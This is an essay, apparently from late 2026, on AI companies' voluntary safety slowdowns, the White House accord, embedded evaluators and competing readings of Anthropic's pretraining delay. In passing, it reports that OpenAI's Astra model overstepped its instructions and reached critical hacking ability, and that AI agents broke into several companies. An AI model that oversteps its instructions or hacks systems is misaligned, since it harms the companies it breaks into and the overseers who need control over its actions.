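On 29 September, about two weeks after Trump's dismissal, the leaders of the big technology companies had lunch at the White House and signed the accord he called "morally binding". Mowshowitz writes in *AI #188* that the accord gave the companies the go-ahead to meet and agree on safety standards, and called on them to bring in embedded evaluators. Official approval made such meetings less risky, though it didn't change competition law.

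Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI.

### What the companies gave up

Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei could all endorse a slowdown without giving anything up. The table lists the actions that made their companies lose something and how much of each an outsider could check.

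| Act | What the company lost | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slowed the scaling of its models, August | Some progress | Very little |
| OpenAI postponed its share listing, September | Money from public investors, for now | The fact, but not the motive |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Sales of a new flagship | The model's absence |
| OpenAI published training measurements, November | Secrecy about its progress | The figures, but not how OpenAI got them |
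| Anthropic admitted embedded evaluators, autumn | Some secrecy and staff time | Whatever Anthropic lets them publish |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining, November | At least six weeks on its next model | Almost nothing |
| Anthropic adopted a 14-day rule, November | Two weeks' use of each new model in capability research | Nothing, unless evaluators check |
| Anthropic moved technical staff to safety, 2026 | Their work on capabilities | Very little |

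OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company keeping a strong model off the market. Although no law required it, OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September after its researchers raised concerns. It said it had to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour. But the company offered customers a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it pitched as nearly as good, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. After the Hugging Face attack, a commercially minded manager would also have been reluctant to sell a model that oversteps its instructions.

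OpenAI's August slowdown had a similar cause. Business Standard reports that the company had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the level of hacking ability it defines as "critical", and later concluded that the model had reached it. OpenAI then delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

Embedded evaluators have made a difference, though less than Amodei's phrase "employee-like access" suggests. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November that its AI was improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in earlier years. Tech Trenches gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and adds that METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said it was proprietary and could have helped competitors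 speed up their own research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

McCandlish's reason is defensible, since a company that cared only about safety might also hide details that would help rivals go faster. But withholding them leaves outsiders unable to judge the central finding, and Anthropic decides what they see. Six METR staff are now getting the wider access that Amodei promised. Mowshowitz, who praised the promise, thinks it has not fully held up in practice at Anthropic or OpenAI, because even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect.

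OpenAI did publish some of its secrets in late November, when Pachocki released figures on how well its models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text they have not seen. The measure is log-perplexity, and lower is better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began solving long-standing mathematical problems one after another. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next token rose from about 37% at 0.99 to about 47% at 0.76.

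Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a level they will not pass until they can monitor their models better, and then on a series of further limits. He expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and OpenAI doesn't know what they will be. With a shared limit, each company would know what restraint means, which matters because cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments collapsed when players didn't know where the danger began. But nobody knows whether the danger starts at the limit the companies would agree on.

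Scores on this measure may not be comparable, because companies train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out. The measure also misses improvements made after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored much the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, though it was far more capable. He still thanked OpenAI for sharing the data, even though doing so put the company at a disadvantage. OpenAI's Pachocki acknowledged that competitors would now see more clearly where the company stood.

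### The releases that continued

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, when Neon came out. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google said Neon ranked first on an index of coding ability. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said he was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei wanted to slow. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

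Releasing a new model does not by itself break a promise any of them made. Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and a company can release a finished model while slowing work on the next one. Hassabis had endorsed a direction without committing Google to anything. Still, Google's public record over these months includes no act of restraint comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's, though it may have shown restraint in private.

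By METR's estimate, the voluntary slowdowns would offset only part of the speedup in AI development. If Anthropic had stopped all work for six weeks and gone twice as fast as before for the rest of the year, it would still have made as much progress that year as it used to make in 92 weeks. At the low end of METR's range, it would have made about 60 weeks' worth.

### Three readings of Anthropic's delay

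In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced the delay and called for a law with five parts: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and powers to slow the most advanced models. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. He suggested that Congress make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

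UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued during the delay, making up some of the lost time, and that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses.

The timing makes the delay look like marketing, a point Tech Trenches emphasizes. Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus on 26 October, among the risks to investors. It listed on 19 November, and eleven days later the same delay was presented as an example of responsible leadership. Nobody outside the company can check the dates of the delay. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage of its normal cycle.

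The share price is only weak evidence for this reading. The shares were up about 7% that morning and closed 15.9% higher, but the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy. Investors had also known about a delay for five weeks, so the price should already have reflected most of its cost. We can therefore learn little from the rise about what investors thought of the delay, and nothing about why Anthropic made it.

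The order of events also counts against the view that the delay was marketing. A company using restraint to sell shares would publicise it before the sale, but Anthropic first mentioned the delay where it was most likely to put buyers off. Lawyers usually advise companies to say little around a listing, which may explain why Anthropic waited to publicise it. Anthropic's staff still had plenty to gain from a high share price on 30 November, because they could not yet sell most of their shares.

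Self-interest could explain the delay. Anthropic told investors that it was meant to strengthen protection against theft of the model's weights. Those weights are among the company's most valuable property, and a purely selfish board would pay to guard them, especially after a summer in which AI agents had broken into several companies. Anthropic may also have been able to wait without losing much ground, as a leader sometimes does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A defender of Anthropic in the same forum discussion thinks that OpenAI lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn, and that Chinese companies were falling behind because American ones had made their models harder to copy. Google's releases make it less clear that Anthropic could safely wait.

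Conscience is one possible explanation for the delay. Amodei says that no incident or credible threat prompted it and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. He has worked on AI safety since before Anthropic existed. In October he wrote that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Moving technical staff to safety work takes people away from improving products. Many employees would know if the delay were fake, and one commenter expected that somebody would speak out.

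The defender also explains why a sincere leader might slow down a little but refuse to stop. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic builds the decisive system quickly, and 60% if anyone else does. If Anthropic stopped alone, the chance would be 60%. If it stayed in and had a one in three chance of finishing first, the chance would be about 67%. But that advantage would disappear if Anthropic's presence sped up the race enough to lower the chance of a good outcome by about seven percentage points, whoever finishes first. The defender does not estimate this effect.

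All three readings have to be consistent with the size of the sacrifice, which appears small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports modelling by forecasters at the AI Futures Project which found that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every 17 days of delay. The group thinks this estimate is slightly low. The company loses much less than six weeks because research continues while pretraining waits.

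The 14-day rule would achieve more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress. In that case, the same model gives a median delay of about two weeks to the full automation of AI research and four weeks to the automation of nearly all office work. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would add about two months to the first and three and a half to five months to the second. But the rule is an experiment, and Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and is exempt. Amodei concedes in the essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

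Conscience and self-interest may also be hard to separate in one person. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, a critique of the September essay, Goertzel (2026) treats the call as both sincere and self-deceived, in that a leader's interests shape what he honestly believes. Someone who benefits from being in front will find arguments for staying there unusually persuasive. This is plausible, but a critic could say it of any sincere leader, whatever the leader did, so evidence can hardly count against it.

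In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress leaked. Under it, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. Two days after the leak, a policy official at the company said it would revise the part about state rules. Amodei's November essay asked for much stronger powers than the draft and said that states should usually be free to go further. Critics can say that the private draft showed what the company wanted, while defenders can reply that the company moved towards stricter regulation after criticism, when its listing made obstacles to growth more expensive.

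The delay was probably real, given the legal risk of a false prospectus, but it required little sacrifice, and an altruist and a prudent owner would both have made it. It therefore shows that Anthropic would give up a little for safety, but not whether it would give up a lot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, similarly judges from the company's whole record that it sometimes does the right thing even when that takes a substantial sacrifice, and at other times disappoints badly.

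Another commenter doubted that Amodei would fake a pause before the last few months of the race, because cheating earlier would destroy trust for a very small gain. That is reassuring about November 2026 but not about the end of the race, since a leader who intended to cheat then would have the same reason to behave well until that point.

### What the four views would have predicted

The summer should have been close to ideal for cooperation based on goodwill and a common fate. The danger had become visible, staff at rival companies had signed the same statement, and the leaders agreed in public. People who rely on explanation predicted that the leaders would change their minds, and they quickly did. Those people would also have expected the leaders to act on this whatever their rivals did, but the leaders mostly didn't. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave up something, but nobody stopped, and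 Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The same day, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but according to Tech Trenches it set no threshold, date or means of enforcement.

People who trust self-interest would have expected the leaders to praise a joint slowdown, refuse to go first, and take precautions that also protected their own companies. That describes the autumn quite well. People with this view would also have expected real limits once the companies could talk to each other and check each other's work. The accord opened the way for talks and Pachocki offered a measure, but the agreement the White House announced in December sets no limits. Two months is a short time to negotiate them, so this prediction has not clearly failed. The limits may be missing because the companies lack assurance, or because their leaders think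 the next step is too safe to justify them.

Those who think that interests diverge would have predicted a modest slowdown, with the benefits of AI as a reason not to go further. Amodei gives that reason, along with his fear of authoritarian states and his belief that careful developers can build AI safely. His "extra year or two" is about the delay that someone who cared only about people alive today might choose. In Bostrom's model, someone facing a 20% risk that halves every year waits 2.6 years. But a leader who cared about future generations and feared China might choose the same delay.

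Mowshowitz has asked whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, and the answer would distinguish between these explanations. If he would, he is in a dilemma that assurance or rules could solve. If he would refuse even then, the game is closer to a deadlock. In January Amodei agreed that a pause by everyone would be better for the world, but his November essay doesn't say how long such a pause should last.

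Leaders who plan to race now and be careful later may also have too little time to be careful. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) argues that this is Anthropic's real strategy, because its behaviour suggests that it means to build the most capable AI it can control and then spend its lead on alignment. CA23 estimates that the lead will be less than a month, whereas the pause at the end of Bostrom's version of the plan lasts between nine months and a little over a year. Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same shortage of time. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate.

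Supporters of binding rules would have predicted promises that nobody could check, audits on the companies' own terms and steady releases from whichever company had promised least, and all of this happened. They would have been less likely to predict that OpenAI would shelve a flagship model without a legal order, or give rivals a view of its progress. The threat of legislation may partly explain this, as it helps to explain DuPont's change of course on CFCs. The remedy they favour remains untested, because Congress has passed none of the powers that Amodei asks for and the accord relies on the companies to keep their word. Until Congress acts, the embedded evaluators and the 14-day rule both depend on the companies' permission.
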